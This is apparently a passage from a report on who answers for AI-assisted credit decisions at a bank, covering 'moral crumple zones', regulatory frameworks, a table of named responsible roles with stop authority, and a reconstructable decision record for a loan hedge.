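The wrong person can also be held accountable. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator becomes a "moral crumple zone" when they are blamed for something they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both, investigators and the press concentrated on the operators' mistakes, although the design of the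 automation had made the situation hard to understand.

A later case shows why such operators are hard to judge. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. This fits Elish's description, but investigators also found that the driver had been looking at a phone, which was careless even if almost anyone would eventually become careless in that job.

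A bank needs to separate what its underwriters control from what their managers control, because excusing every underwriter would remove a reason to pay attention. Suppose an underwriter is given 200 files in an eight-hour day and needs ten minutes to check each one properly, which leaves time for only 48. If an error gets through in one of the other 152, the manager who set the workload is mainly responsible. If the underwriter had time to check the accounts but approved the loan without looking at them, the underwriter is at fault.

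The AI Act helps somewhat, because its duties and fines fall mainly on organisations rather than on the employee who approved the decision. Britain goes further for banks with its Senior Managers Regime, which assigns responsibilities to named executives and lets regulators penalise those who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. A bank can still dismiss the underwriter under either rule.

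### Who is responsible for the manufacturer's loan

If the bank in the running example is a large American one, SR 26-2 covers its default model and the OCC's framework is the closest guide to its LLM. The EU's rules on credit scoring and automated decisions protect individuals, so they would not protect the manufacturer even if the bank were European. The bank therefore has a lot of freedom to assign the roles. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's suggestions include accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI. One reasonable arrangement is to make a single named person responsible for each task.

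| Task | Person | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Own the default model | Head of credit modelling | Answers for its data, purpose and known faults |
| Own the use of the LLM | Head of credit research | Defines which questions staff may ask it and which sources it must cite |
| Validate both | Head of model validation | Reports to the chief risk officer, earns no bonus from lending and can block a model's use |
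| Decide on the hedge | Chair of the credit committee | Signs the decision and the reasons |
| Stop either system | Chief risk officer or a named deputy | Needs no consent from the lending business |
| Audit the arrangement | Head of internal audit | Checks that the others did their jobs, without repeating the validation |

After a stop, the system should go back into use only when the head of validation agrees in writing. The owner can't give that approval, because the owner has an interest in restarting the model.

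The bank should write down each system's permitted use precisely enough to test. Suppose it approved the LLM only for summarising documents, and an analyst asks it for a default probability. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC would allow examiners to treat the unapproved use as a control failure even if the result looked reasonable. Nobody has checked whether the LLM's probabilities are calibrated, and the committee wouldn't know that.

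Naming these people makes it possible to trace a mistake. If the committee goes without protection because the data feed omitted a cancelled order, the head of credit modelling has to explain the omission. If the head of validation had warned about the feed, whoever overruled the warning has to explain why. If the committee received the warning and ignored it, the chair answers for the choice.

### A record that an outsider can check

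The bank also needs a record that would let someone who wasn't present reconstruct the decision. The OCC's framework includes keeping records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). A record for the loan could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Options | No protection, protection on half or all of the loan, selling part of it, more collateral |
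| Committee's forecast | 15%, with each member's estimate, recorded before anyone saw the model's |
| Model's forecast | 7%, with the model's version and the date of the data |
| Weights | Equal, agreed before anyone saw the forecasts |
| Combined forecast | 11% |
| Threshold | 10%, from a $4 million cost and a $40 million saving, with the source of each |
| Evidence | The LLM's memo, prompt and search results, and which sources the members opened |
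| Objections | A member's doubt about the $40 million figure, and the answer |
| Decision | Buy protection on the whole loan, signed by the chair, with the time |
| Next check | In three months, or at once if another large order falls through |

An outsider can repeat the calculation and get the same answer. When the committee chose the weights matters as much as the numbers, because a committee that chose them after seeing the forecasts could justify either decision. The chief risk officer should therefore store the weights and the members' estimates where nobody on the committee can edit them.

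The bank has to keep the memo itself, since the LLM might not write the same one again. The AI Act generally requires a high-risk system's logs to be kept for at least six months, which is too short to compare a one-year default forecast with the outcome. For this loan, the bank should keep the full record at least until the manufacturer has repaid and any dispute over the protection is settled.
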